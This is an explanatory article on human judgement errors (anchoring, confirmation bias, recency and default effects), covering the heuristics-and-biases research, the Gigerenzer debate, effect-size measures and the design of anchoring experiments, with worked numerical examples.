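# Anchoring, confirmation bias, recency and default effects: how judgement errors are measured and when a rule does better

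## What heuristics and biases are, and where the four errors come from

People seldom work out a judgement in full. When asked what a house is worth or whether a job applicant will do well, they use a simpler procedure, which psychologists call a heuristic. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman's Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2002), gives the example of someone who wonders what share of long-distance relationships end within a year. That person probably has no figures and may instead judge by how easily a few quick breakups come to mind.

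Heuristics are mental shortcuts that save time and often work well enough, but they can also go wrong in predictable directions. Researchers have studied four errors of judgement extensively. In anchoring, people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen. Confirmation bias means seeking, interpreting or weighing evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. A recency effect occurs when the same evidence counts for more if it comes later. Default effects occur when people keep a preselected option more often than they would choose it if nothing were preselected.

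People easily confuse two kinds of error, bias and noise. Bias is error that goes in the same direction on average, across people or cases. Noise is unwanted scatter among answers to the same case, with no common direction. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a bathroom scale, which is biased if it always reads four pounds light and noisy if it shows two different weights when the same person steps on it twice.

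Noise is easier to measure than bias because it can be measured without knowing the correct answer. Kahneman and his co-authors asked about 70 professionals in one financial firm and about 50 in another to put a dollar amount on the same few case files. For every pair of employees, they expressed the gap between the two amounts as a percentage of the pair's average, so answers of $600 and $1,000 give a gap of 50%. The average gap was 48% in one firm and 60% in the other. Executives had expected 5% to 10%. Amounts that far apart cannot all be close to the correct one, whatever it is. Detecting bias does require a known correct answer, because biased judgements can be consistent with one another.

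### The 1974 paper

In 1967 the prevailing view of human judgement was fairly favourable. A review of more than 160 experiments had concluded that probability theory and statistics could form the basis for models of how people draw inferences, and had described the mind as an "intuitive statistician", as Lejarraga and Hertwig recount. Two years later Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky surveyed 84 people at two psychology meetings, including several who had written statistics textbooks. The respondents put too much trust in small samples, although most could have worked out the right answers with a quick calculation. Kahneman and Frederick (2012), in *Representativeness Revisited*, date the research programme from that survey.

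The best-known statement of the heuristics and biases approach is Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), published in *Science*. Tversky and Kahneman compared judging probability with judging distance. People judge an object to be closer when they see it more sharply. This rule has some validity, because more distant objects in any one scene do look more blurred, but people who rely on it overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them on a clear day. They argued that intuitive judgements of probability rely on similar shortcuts, which are "highly economical and usually effective" but produce errors whose direction one can predict from the cue people are using.

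Kahneman later found a gap in the comparison with judging distance. Observers know whether the day is hazy and could allow for it, but mostly they do not. An error therefore requires both a misleading impression and a failure to correct it.

The paper described three heuristics. One of them, representativeness, means judging the probability that something belongs to a category by how much it resembles a typical member. When people are told that Steve is shy, helpful and "a meek and tidy soul", they rank his possible occupations by probability in the same order as by resemblance, so librarian ranks high. Ranking by resemblance doesn't account for the fact that farmers far outnumber librarians.

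To test the point, Tversky and Kahneman gave people short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from 100 professionals, and asked how likely each was to describe an engineer. One group read that the 100 consisted of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, the other that it was 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, fixes how far apart the two groups should be. The odds after reading a sketch equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a factor for how much better the sketch fits an engineer than a lawyer. That factor is the same for both groups, so it cancels when one divides one group's odds by the other's:

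(70/30) ÷ (30/70) = 5.44

The first group's odds should therefore have been more than five times the second's, whatever the sketch contained, but the two groups gave almost the same answers. For a sketch written to be uninformative ("Dick", aged 30, married, able, well liked), both groups put the chance at 50%, when the right answers were 70% for the first group and 30% for the second. With no sketch, people answered correctly.

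A stricter experiment on the same heuristic used three groups and a sketch of a fictitious graduate student, Tom W. One group ranked nine fields of study by how much Tom resembled their typical student, another estimated how many students each field had, and the last ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be in them. The researchers had written the sketch to fit the small fields, and had told the last group that it was based on dubious tests. That group should therefore have favoured the large fields, but its average rankings correlated at 0.97 with the resemblance rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is strong evidence that people answered the question about likelihood by judging resemblance.

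In a related puzzle, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and rate her as more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Wong, Cheng and Feldman reran a version with 1,032 participants in separate groups and found the effect again for Linda.

Availability means judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It generally helps, because people recall common things faster. It fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall. Tversky and Kahneman read out lists of well-known men and women, and listeners thought each list held more of whichever sex had the more famous names. Most people also judge that more English words begin with *r* than have *r* as their third letter. The reverse is true, but it is easier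 to think of words by their first letter.

In the remaining heuristic, adjustment from an anchor, people start from an initial value and adjust it, usually not far enough. The initial value may come from outside, such as a number spun on a wheel of fortune, or from the person's own partial calculation. In one experiment, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product on a blackboard. The median answer was 512 among those who saw 1×2×3×4×5×6×7×8, and 2,250 among those who saw the same numbers in descending order and so reached larger partial results first. Both medians were far below the correct answer, 40,320.

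Rewards for correct answers did not remove several of these errors, and people with extensive statistical training made similar ones when a problem was less transparent. This counts against the idea that participants were merely careless. The experiments provide much less evidence about the other half of the claim, that the shortcuts are usually effective. Tversky and Kahneman picked problems in which the shortcut and the correct rule give different answers. Such problems are well suited to showing which shortcut people use, but they can't show how often it leads them to a wrong answer in everyday life. Others, including Gerd Gigerenzer in *The rationality wars* (2024), dispute which rule should count as correct.

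### Four errors with separate histories

Anchoring is the only one of the four errors that the 1974 paper treats as a heuristic in its own right. The paper never defined "heuristic", and when Kahneman and Shane Frederick defined it decades later, they limited it to cases in which a person replaces the quantity in question with a related one that comes to mind more readily, as with Tom W. Kahneman acknowledges that anchoring doesn't fit this definition, because an anchor brings to mind a particular value of the same quantity the person is trying to estimate. Starting from a number and adjusting is still a heuristic in the looser sense of any simpler procedure for answering a hard question.

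Research on confirmation bias goes back to the reasoning experiments of the 1960s. In the first, reported in Peter Wason's *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960), people tried to discover a rule by proposing examples of it. Wason wanted to know whether people try to refute their own hypotheses, a question he took from the philosophy of science. No single shortcut obviously explains confirmation bias, since it can involve how people look for evidence, interpret it or weigh it, and a wish to be right may affect each of these. Tversky and Kahneman had deliberately left wishful thinking out of their account.

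The idea of recency comes from research on memory and attitudes, in which psychologists changed the order of items in a list, or of arguments for and against something, and recorded what people remembered or believed afterwards. Availability may explain part of the effect. Tversky and Kahneman remarked that recent events are probably easier to recall, and that seeing an overturned car temporarily makes people think accidents are more likely. This explains judgements of frequency, but it does not obviously explain why a juror who has all the evidence written down would still give more weight to the last witness.

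Default effects entered the literature later, through economics. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave students a series of imaginary decisions. Some read that they had inherited money and could invest it in any of several ways; others read that the money they inherited was already invested in one of them. Students chose an option more often when it was already in place. Samuelson and Zeckhauser suggested a range of possible causes, including convenience, habit, fear, company policy and failure to notice that there was a decision to make. Some of these are consistent with rational choice, and a person who stays put because switching is a nuisance may be making no error.

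These differences matter most for remedies, since explaining mental shortcuts will do little for someone who never noticed they had a choice. They matter less for measurement, because researchers can establish that an anchor or a default changes people's answers, and by how much, without knowing why.

### What a comparison between groups can reveal

The basic method is to randomly assign people to one of two versions of a question. In one example, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. Some respondents choose between a programme that saves 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A substantial majority choose the certain option. The other respondents see the same two options described by deaths instead of lives saved. They read that 400 people will die under the first programme, and that the second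 has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die. A clear majority of this group choose the gamble.

No single respondent has made a visible mistake, because caution and gambling are both defensible here. But chance decided who read which version, so the two groups should be alike on average in values, intelligence and everything else. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording caused the difference. People who compare the two versions nearly always agree that the wording should not matter, so an investigator can detect bias without knowing the right answer.

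The result usually depends on whether each person sees only one version. Kahneman describes a study in which people priced sets of dinnerware in a clearance sale. One set had 24 pieces, all intact. The other had the same 24 plus 16 more, of which seven were intact and nine broken. People who saw only the smaller set would pay $33 on average, while people who saw only the larger would pay $23, even though it had seven more intact pieces. If people really valued the two sets equally, a gap that wide would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such studies. People who saw both sets side by side consistently offered more for the larger one, because the comparison showed them the rule that adding intact pieces should not lower a set's value.

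Sometimes the sign of bias is that groups' answers do not differ when they should, as in the engineer and lawyer experiment. When groups do differ, the gap does not measure the whole error. In the multiplication task, the two medians were 1,738 apart, but both were more than 38,000 below the correct answer. A gap between averages also cannot identify which individuals the wording swayed.

### How to read the size of a gap

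Suppose two randomly formed groups value the same house after seeing different asking prices, and their averages come out at $260,000 and $240,000. Whether $20,000 is a lot depends partly on how much people disagree anyway. The standardised effect size, written *d*, divides the gap between the averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their group's average. (A close relative, *g*, includes a small correction for small samples.) If the standard deviation is $40,000,

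*d* = (260,000 − 240,000) ÷ 40,000 = 0.5

If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 means the average member of the higher group is above about 69% of the lower group. For a *d* of 0.2 the figure is about 58%, and for 0 it is 50%. If the valuers' answers varied more, with a standard deviation of $80,000, the same $20,000 gap would give a *d* of only 0.25. Readers who care about the money therefore need the raw gap as well.

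The same arithmetic works for one group measured against a neutral point. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a repeat of the letter-position task with about 2,900 people. Their answers leaned towards the first position by 0.79 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.59, and 0.79 ÷ 1.59 is again about 0.5. The number of participants rules out luck as an explanation for the lean, but it doesn't show that the lean is large.

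For choices between options, a difference in percentage points is usually clearer. Samuelson and Zeckhauser translated their results into an imaginary election. Two candidates who would split the vote evenly if neither held office would get 59% and 41% if one were the incumbent. Incumbency adds nine percentage points, or nine votes in every hundred cast. Nine is 18% of 50, so a report that gives only the 18% increase can make the effect sound twice as big. With four equal candidates, the incumbent's share would rise from 25% to 38.5%, an increase of 13.5 points, or 54%.

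These figures mean little until someone has settled what the right answers were. A test of any judge, meaning anyone whose judgement is in question, therefore starts with choosing a standard, the rule or true value that makes an answer right or wrong. The next step is to measure the error with a design suited to it. The third is to establish how large the effect is and whether it holds for other people, other tasks and higher stakes. Even famous results need this check. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) covers new runs of 28 classic experiments on judgement and social psychology, 16 of which came out as the originals had. The last step is to decide whether to train the judge, change how the question is presented to them, or hand the decision to a formula.

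## Choosing the standard against which a judgement counts as wrong

Researchers use three standards to decide whether a judgement is wrong: accuracy, consistency and probability theory. A person's judgements can meet one standard and fail another, so anyone who claims to have found a bias has to say which standard they are using and why it applies.

Accuracy is closeness to a known true value. Anyone can check an estimate of how many African countries belong to the United Nations by counting them. Few people object to this standard, but many judgements, such as the proper sentence for a burglary, have no true value to look up. Accuracy in a single case is also a poor measure of how good a judgement was. When a good forecaster puts the chance of rain at 20%, it will still rain on about one in five of those days.

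Consistency requires that an answer stay the same when only an irrelevant feature of the question changes. Experiments with two versions of a question rely on this standard. But a judge can be consistently wrong, and somebody has to decide which features are irrelevant.

Probability theory sets rules for how degrees of belief should fit together. The Linda problem tests one of them, the conjunction rule: two things can't be more probable together than either is alone. Another is Bayes's rule, which supplied the right answers in the engineer and lawyer experiment. In terms of odds, it is:

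odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (Gigerenzer, 2018) gives the example of a disease that one person in ten has. A test comes back positive for 90% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it. Before the test, the odds that a random person is ill are 1:9. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, which multiplies the odds to 9:9, a 50% chance. Counting people gives the same answer. Of every 100 people, nine of the ten who are ill test positive, and so do nine of the 90 who are healthy, so half of the 18 positive results come from ill people.

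Suppose the person then takes a second, independent test whose result is three times as likely in healthy people as in ill ones. The odds of illness fall from 1:1 to 1:3, a probability of 25%. With the tests in the opposite order, the odds would have gone from 1:9 to 1:27 and then to 9:27, which is also 1:3.

### Which standard applies to each error

Researchers usually judge anchoring by consistency, since two groups who saw different arbitrary numbers should give the same estimates on average. A gap between the groups doesn't show that either group's estimates were far from the truth. If people tend to guess too low, a high anchor may bring their estimates closer to it.

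The usual standard for confirmation bias is probability theory. Bayes's rule determines how far evidence should move a belief but does not supply the belief a person starts with, so two people who start from different odds can read the same report, follow the rule perfectly and still disagree. They may also disagree about the likelihood ratio, because someone with good grounds for a belief has some reason to suspect that a study contradicting it is faulty. *Weighting Bayesian information in human judgment under uncertainty* treats anchoring, confirmation bias and status quo bias alike as giving too much weight to what a person started with, but an investigator needs to know the right weight to call it too much.

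Recency effects violate consistency because, under Bayes's rule, the order of independent pieces of evidence should not change the final odds, as with the two medical tests. This holds only if the situation stays the same. Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, imagines a parent in a jungle who has to let a child either swim in the river or climb trees. In the last 100 years, a crocodile has killed one child in the river, and a dozen children have died falling from trees. Yesterday a crocodile ate a neighbour's child. Adding that death makes the count two to twelve, so the river still looks much safer. But the parent may suspect that crocodiles have moved in, and if they have, the old count no longer reflects how dangerous the river is.

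Researchers also judge default effects by consistency. By this standard, the share of people who end up with an option should not depend on whether it was preselected. A difference in that share does not show which option suits people better, or whether those who kept the default made a mistake.

### The dispute of 1991 to 1996

In a 1991 paper, Gigerenzer attacked psychologists' use of probability theory as a standard. Frequentist statisticians define probability as how often something happens in a long series of cases. On that view, probability theory does not apply to whether Linda, one particular woman, is a bank teller, so people who give odd answers about her break none of its rules. Gigerenzer also objected that researchers applied formulas without checking the assumptions behind them. The proportion of engineers in a group gives the right starting odds only if somebody picked the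 personality sketch at random from that group. Participants in the engineer and lawyer experiment read that this had happened, but the researchers had made the sketches up. When Gigerenzer and two colleagues let participants draw the sketches from an urn themselves, the participants' answers were closer to Bayes's rule than to complete neglect of the proportions.

The paper's second argument was that some errors shrink when questions ask about frequencies. In one experiment, 80 people answered general-knowledge questions and rated their confidence in each answer. Their confidence averaged 67%, but they got only 52% right. After each set of 50 questions, they also estimated how many they had got right. These estimates averaged 52%, and the true figure was 53%. In an experiment by Klaus Fiedler, 91% of people ranked "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller" for Linda. When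 asked how many of 100 women fitting Linda's description were in each group, only 22% made the corresponding error.

A medical problem gave a similar result. If a disease affects one person in 1,000 and a test wrongly comes back positive for 5% of healthy people, someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of being ill. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby found that 12% of participants reached this answer from the original wording. When the problem described a random sample of 1,000 people and asked how many of those who tested positive were ill, 76% did. The new wording also supplied some missing facts, but their other versions suggested that using frequencies accounted for most of the improvement.

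Gigerenzer's third complaint was that the heuristics were too vague to test. Saying that people neglect the proportion of engineers because they judge by resemblance does little more than describe what they did. Researchers could explain the opposite result just as easily by saying that people had anchored on the proportion.

Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that Gigerenzer had misdescribed their position. By their count, only two of the twelve biases in the 1974 paper concerned the probability of single events, so the frequentist objection did not apply to the other ten, which included anchoring. (Gigerenzer counted thirteen biases, five of them with single-event examples.) They had never claimed that wording was unimportant, and had reported in 1983 that people make fewer errors with frequencies. In that study, people estimated how many men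 in a health survey had had a heart attack, and how many were both over 55 and had had one. Of those who answered in percentages, 65% gave the second group the higher figure, which is impossible, compared with 25% of those who answered in numbers out of 100.

They also had evidence that frequency judgements go wrong. People estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of text end in *-ing*, and how many have *n* as their sixth letter. Every seven-letter word ending in *-ing* has *n* as its sixth letter, yet the median estimate for *-ing* words was nearly three times as high.

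In a new version of the Linda problem, students read that 1,000 women fitted her description. Among those who estimated both groups, 64% obeyed the conjunction rule, giving a number for feminist bank tellers no higher than their number for bank tellers. Among students who estimated only one group, the median answers were 13 to 20 for bank tellers and more than 50 for feminist bank tellers. Frequencies therefore seem to help mainly by making it obvious that one group contains the other, which people can notice only if they see both.

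Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, answered that nobody in the separate groups had contradicted themselves. Kahneman and Tversky had already compared this objection to saying that a trial can't show one drug is better than another because no patient took both. Gigerenzer also argued that people may sensibly take "probable" to mean "plausible", and that 20% to 50% of participants seem to assume that the plain "bank teller" is not a feminist. That assumption could explain many answers to the original problem, but not the gap between separate groups, because nobody in them saw both descriptions.

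Kahneman and Tversky conceded that people generally give background proportions too little weight but do not ignore them, a milder claim than the usual term, "base-rate neglect", suggests. Gigerenzer conceded that frequency judgements can fail, and that Kahneman and Tversky had been the first to show that frequencies reduce conjunction errors.

Gigerenzer did not settle with Kahneman and Tversky whether the rules of probability apply to single events. Kahneman and Tversky thought a patient could fairly complain about a surgeon who was "99% confident" of a recovery but was right only 75% of the time when that confident. They and Gigerenzer also disagreed about how precise a theory must be. Gigerenzer wanted models that predict when a given heuristic will operate, and Kahneman and Tversky replied that much good psychology would fail that test. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins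 goes through the exchange point by point, largely sides with Kahneman and Tversky on single events, and finds Gigerenzer strongest on the need for better models.

The frequentist objection does little to weaken research on anchoring, recency or defaults, because researchers can measure all three without asking anyone for the probability of a single event. The objection about unchecked assumptions is more serious because it applies to any experiment in which participants may have assumed something that the researchers did not.

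### The "bias bias" and ecological rationality

Gigerenzer (2018) argued that behavioural economists have a bias of their own, the "bias bias", which is a tendency to see systematic errors where there is only random error or no verifiable error at all.

In one example, someone tosses a fair coin four times. Most people think two heads followed by a tail (HHT) is more likely to appear somewhere in the sequence than three heads in a row (HHH), and they are right. Of the 16 possible sequences, four contain HHT (HHHT, HHTH, HHTT and THHT) and three contain HHH (HHHH, HHHT and THHH). Psychologists had called the preference for HHT a fallacy, because any three tosses are equally likely to produce either pattern. Both patterns occur four times in total across the 16 sequences, but HHHH contains HHH twice. The difference can be large with longer patterns and more tosses. In 20 tosses, the chance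 of seeing at least one HHHH is about 50%, compared with about 75% for HHHT.

The intuition is still wrong if there are only three tosses, or if two heads have already come up and the question is what comes next. So whether people have made an error depends on which question they thought they were answering. Arithmetic can't settle which question that was, but it does show that researchers can mark a correct answer as wrong.

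Investigators can mistake random error for bias. In one study, 39 students estimated how many Americans die each year from 41 causes, and they seemed to overestimate deaths from rare causes and underestimate deaths from common ones. Hertwig and colleagues repeated the study and found the same pattern when they predicted the estimates from the true figures. When they predicted the true figures from the estimates, the pattern reversed, and people seemed to underestimate deaths from rare causes. Random error flattens the regression line in both analyses, so investigators should run both before calling such a pattern a bias.

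In his 2024 retrospective, Gigerenzer argues that the two sides disagree about what good reasoning is, not only about how often people reason badly. His own standard is ecological rationality, under which a way of deciding is rational if it works well in the environment where people use it. Consistency and Bayes's rule suit "small worlds" such as roulette, where one can list every possible outcome and its consequences. Bayes's rule also needs a stable world, so that the past can guide the starting odds.

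A simple rule can be biased and still beat a more complicated one. The average squared error of a set of estimates equals the square of their bias plus the square of their standard deviation. A rule that is always 3 units too high therefore has an average squared error of 9, compared with 16 for a rule that is right on average but whose estimates have a standard deviation of 4.

Gigerenzer describes the retrospective as a contestant's view. Ecological rationality still needs a measure of what "works well", which is usually accuracy in a particular environment. Anyone who defends a judge on these grounds should name that environment and show that the shortcut succeeds there. Otherwise they could excuse any mistake by imagining a world in which it would have been right.

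### When stopping early is the best policy

The theory of resource rationality takes into account the time and effort that thinking requires. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), a resource-rational agent chooses a way of deciding by considering both the expected results and how much time and effort the thinking would take.

The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder, Tom Griffiths and colleagues applied this idea to anchoring. In their model, which *Pause before action* summarises, people repeatedly consider small changes to their current estimate. They are more likely to accept a change the more probable the new value seems compared with the current one. If they start from the anchor and stop early, their estimate stays too close to it.

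Suppose the anchor is 100 units below the truth, and each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap on average. Each unit of error costs $1, and each step takes $5 worth of time. The first step reduces the cost of error by $20 and the second by $16. The seventh saves $5.24, which is just worth the time, but the eighth would save only $4.19. The best policy is therefore to stop after seven steps, when the estimate is still about 21 units too low. If each step costs $10, the best policy is to stop after four, when the estimate is about 41 units too low.

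The estimate is still biased when judged by accuracy, and a buyer who relies on it will pay the wrong price. But the person who made it has not reasoned badly, because the benefit of thinking longer would not have justified the extra time and effort.

The resource-rational account of anchoring would be weakened if anchoring stayed the same when delay mattered less or errors mattered more. *Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations* (2020) reports that Lieder and Griffiths found the predicted changes. Incentives reduced anchoring whether people generated the anchor themselves or the experimenter supplied it, contrary to earlier work by Epley and Gilovich.

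The theory also predicts that anchoring gets worse when thinking is harder. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* cites an experiment in which mentally depleted people did adjust less, but its own study found that grogginess after being woken at night did not magnify anchoring. A defender of the theory could reply that grogginess did not make adjustment take more effort, but would need a separate measure of that effort. If researchers infer the effort from the size of the bias, no result can count against the theory. Stopping early also doesn't explain why people would start from a number they know came from a wheel of fortune.

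A similar argument applies to defaults. In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011), analysing an alternative takes effort, so someone who is fairly happy with their current plan may rationally decide not to look at others. If starting the analysis takes more effort when there are more alternatives, this could also explain why Samuelson and Zeckhauser sometimes found that adding alternatives strengthened the preference for the status quo.

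### Could the anchor, the order or the default have carried information?

A change in people's answers is evidence of bias only if whatever prompted it was irrelevant to the answer. Gigerenzer points out that the problem about a disease that will kill 600 people describes the certain option incompletely. It mentions the 200 people who will be saved but not the other 400, whereas it describes both outcomes of the gamble. Some readers infer that at least 200 will be saved. In several studies, the effect of the wording disappeared when researchers added what would happen to the other 400.

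Researchers can test whether a cue carries information by observing when people choose to use it. McKenzie and Nelson asked people to describe the results of a medical treatment. When fewer patients survived without the treatment, 80% to 94% of speakers gave the survival rate rather than the death rate. A patient who hears a survival rate therefore has some reason to be encouraged.

The same check works for the errors discussed here. An asking price comes from a seller who knows something about the house, while a number from a wheel of fortune is unrelated to it. Later evidence may be more up to date than earlier evidence, or may be a reply to it. People may take a default as advice from whoever set it. In a study of organ donation, Johnson and Goldstein found that the default had a substantial influence even when changing it took a single mouse click, which suggests that effort was not the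 main reason people kept it.

If a cue might be informative, an investigator can show participants that chance alone determined it, for example by having them draw the anchor from an urn. If the anchor still affects their judgements, the effect is much harder to defend as a sensible inference. Outside the laboratory this is often impossible, so the investigator has to estimate how informative the cue was. If high asking prices are somewhat more common for valuable houses, a valuer who sees a high asking price should raise the estimate somewhat, and only an increase beyond that is bias.

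## How to measure anchoring

Researchers usually measure anchoring with two questions. The first asks whether a quantity is higher or lower than a particular number, the anchor. The second asks for an estimate of the quantity. One randomly chosen group gets a high anchor and another gets a low one.

In the best-known example, from Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 paper, people estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The experimenters first spun a wheel of fortune in front of them to produce a number between 0 and 100. Participants judged whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to reach their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group whose number was 10 and 45% in the group whose number was 65.

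The anchoring index divides the gap between the two medians by the gap between the two anchors:

anchoring index = (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20 ÷ 55 ≈ 0.36

The index is 0 if the anchors made no difference to the typical estimate, and 1 if the typical estimates ended up as far apart as the anchors. At 0.36, every ten-point difference on the wheel moved the typical estimate by about 3.6 points. The index uses medians because a few wild guesses can distort an average.

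The anchoring index describes groups, not individuals. Röseler, Weber and colleagues found that scores meant to show how susceptible each person is to anchoring are unreliable (*Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*).

### Adding a group that sees no anchor

The wheel-of-fortune comparison can't show whether the 10 pulled estimates down, the 65 pulled them up, or both did. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, solved this by adding a calibration group that gave estimates without seeing an anchor.

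They also chose the anchors from the calibration group's estimates, which were made without an anchor. The low anchor was the 15th percentile, the value that 15% of the estimates fell below, and the high anchor was the 85th percentile. This gave anchors of 14 and 127 for the number of United Nations members, and roughly 610 and 13,870 metres for the height of Mount Everest, which is about 8,850 metres.

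Suppose the calibration group's median estimate for the length of a river is 1,000 km, and its 15th and 85th percentiles are 400 km and 2,000 km. Two new groups see those numbers as anchors, and their medians come out at 700 km and 1,600 km. The overall index is 900 ÷ 1,600, or about 0.56. The calibration group makes it possible to work out the pull of each anchor separately:

low anchor: (1,000 − 700) ÷ (1,000 − 400) = 0.5

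high anchor: (1,600 − 1,000) ÷ (2,000 − 1,000) = 0.6

In this example the high anchor pulled a little harder, a pattern that several real studies have also found.

An investigator can also convert each anchored estimate into a percentile of the calibration group's unanchored estimates. For example, an estimate of 1,600 km might be higher than 78% of them. Percentiles have no units, so the investigator can combine results from questions about heights, dates and speeds.

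The calibration group's estimates can also be used to check answers to the first question. Only 15% of the group gave an estimate above the high anchor, so about 15% of the people who see that anchor should answer "higher". If many more do, the anchor has changed their view before they make any estimate. Jacowitz and Kahneman found a bias of this kind in people's first answers.

Some researchers instead set the anchors one standard deviation above and below the calibration group's mean. *Anchoring effect*, a guide to running the experiment in class, describes this as the usual choice. If the estimates follow a bell curve, these anchors fall at about the 16th and 84th percentiles, so the two methods give nearly the same anchors. The results can differ a lot when a few people guess enormous numbers, because those guesses inflate the standard deviation and may even push the low anchor below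 zero.

Readers should check the formula behind an "anchoring index" before comparing it with 0.36, because researchers also use other ratios. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) divides the distance between the estimate and the anchor by the distance between the true value and the anchor. On this measure, 0 means that the person stayed at the anchor and 1 means that they reached the true value, so a high score means little anchoring.

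That ratio also depends on how much people know. Someone who ignores anchors completely might believe that two cities are 600 km apart when the true distance is 500 km. After an anchor of 700 km, this person's score is 100 ÷ 200 = 0.5, as if they had started at the anchor and adjusted only halfway to the true distance. After an anchor of 300 km, it is 300 ÷ 200 = 1.5. The anchoring index for a group of such people would correctly be 0, because they answer 600 km after either anchor.

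### How large the effect is

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis by Schley and Weingarten in *Management Science*, combined 2,601 measurements of anchoring. The average standardised effect was *g* = 0.825, which means the average person shown a high anchor gives a higher estimate than about 80% of people shown a low one. The average remained large after they allowed for extensive publication bias. Unlike the anchoring index, a standardised effect depends on how much individual estimates vary, so 0.825 can't be compared directly with the index of 0.36 from the wheel-of-fortune experiment.

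The effect varied widely between studies. About 94% of the variation among their results was due to something other than chance. The narrow 95% confidence interval (0.765 to 0.884) measures the precision of the average, not how much the effect varies. The average of about 0.8 is therefore a poor guide to the effect of any particular kind of anchor.

Anchoring has smaller effects on what people will pay. Researchers typically show participants an item and ask whether they would buy it for a certain number of dollars, then ask for the most they would pay. A few studies make the answers binding by drawing a price at random. Participants who offered more than that price buy the item at the price drawn, and the others buy nothing. Participants gain nothing by misstating what the item is worth to them, because their answer affects whether they buy but not what they pay.

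In *Anchoring in Economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides pooled 53 studies of buying and selling prices. They measured anchoring by the correlation between the anchor and the price people gave, because they lacked the raw data needed to calculate the anchoring index for 29 of the studies. The correlation averaged 0.27, which corresponds to a standardised effect of about 0.55 if half the participants see each anchor.

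The effect of anchors also varied widely across the price studies, from hardly any in some settings to a large effect in others. If true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that Li and colleagues estimated, about two-thirds of studies would have a true correlation between 0.01 and 0.49.

Early price studies tended to find stronger effects than later ones. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported that the last two digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for ordinary products. According to Collins in *Replicating anchoring effects*, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure and found very weak anchoring for common goods and none for lotteries.

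### What each design choice changes

Comparing published studies is a weak way to find out which features of an experiment matter, because studies that differ in one feature usually differ in others. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* provides stronger evidence from a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people that tested many of these features directly. The experiment first appeared alongside the meta-analysis in an earlier paper, *50 Years of Anchoring*, so the two papers are not independent projects.

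Researchers choose whether the anchor carries any information. In the price studies, the correlation averaged about 0.2 when the anchor was openly random, nearly 0.3 when researchers gave a number without explaining it, and just over 0.4 when the number had some bearing on the item, such as a price another person had paid. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* and the metastudy also found weaker effects for less informative anchors.

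A visibly random number gives participants no good reason to treat the anchor as a hint about the answer, but investigators who use one should expect a smaller effect. An unexplained number doesn't rule this out, since participants may assume that the experimenter chose it for a reason. Many recent experiments describe the anchor as another participant's answer, which makes the task resemble taking advice.

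In the metastudy, more extreme anchors had larger effects, although some earlier work had found that moderate anchors have more influence than very extreme ones. In other experiments, impossible anchors worked about as well as plausible ones. When people estimated the year of Einstein's first visit to the United States, for example, anchors of 1215 and 1992 affected their answers as much as more reasonable dates did.

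Such results are hard to compare partly because a more extreme anchor can increase the gap between groups while reducing the index. If the high number on the wheel of fortune had been 95 instead of 65, and the median estimate had risen from 45% to 50%, the gap would have grown from 20 points to 25. The index would have fallen from 0.36 to 0.29 (25 ÷ 85).

Researchers also choose whether to ask people to compare the anchor with the quantity they are estimating. There is poor evidence for incidental anchoring, some researchers' claim that a number can influence estimates merely by being in view. In one study of this effect, people said how much they would pay for a meal at a restaurant named either Studio 17 or Studio 97. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found reduced effects or none for incidental anchors, and Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* notes that David Shanks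 and colleagues were similarly sceptical after a meta-analysis and new experiments.

The comparison question may matter less than whether the number concerns the thing people are judging. The average correlation was 0.28 in price studies that used the standard two questions and 0.25 in those that used another procedure. In some of these other studies, the anchor was a label or list price on the item, so participants had an obvious reason to connect it with the item's value.

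In the price studies, the correlation averaged 0.28 when the anchor and the answer were in the same unit and 0.14 when they were in different units. For example, researchers in one study gave a hotel's price per week and asked for a value per night. Only six studies used different units, and their results are compatible with no anchoring effect.

Other features that made little or no difference in the metastudy included how precise the anchor was, whether participants were told if the true value was above or below it, and whether a page break separated the anchor from the estimate. In meta-analysis, however, telling people the direction had appeared to change the anchoring effect.

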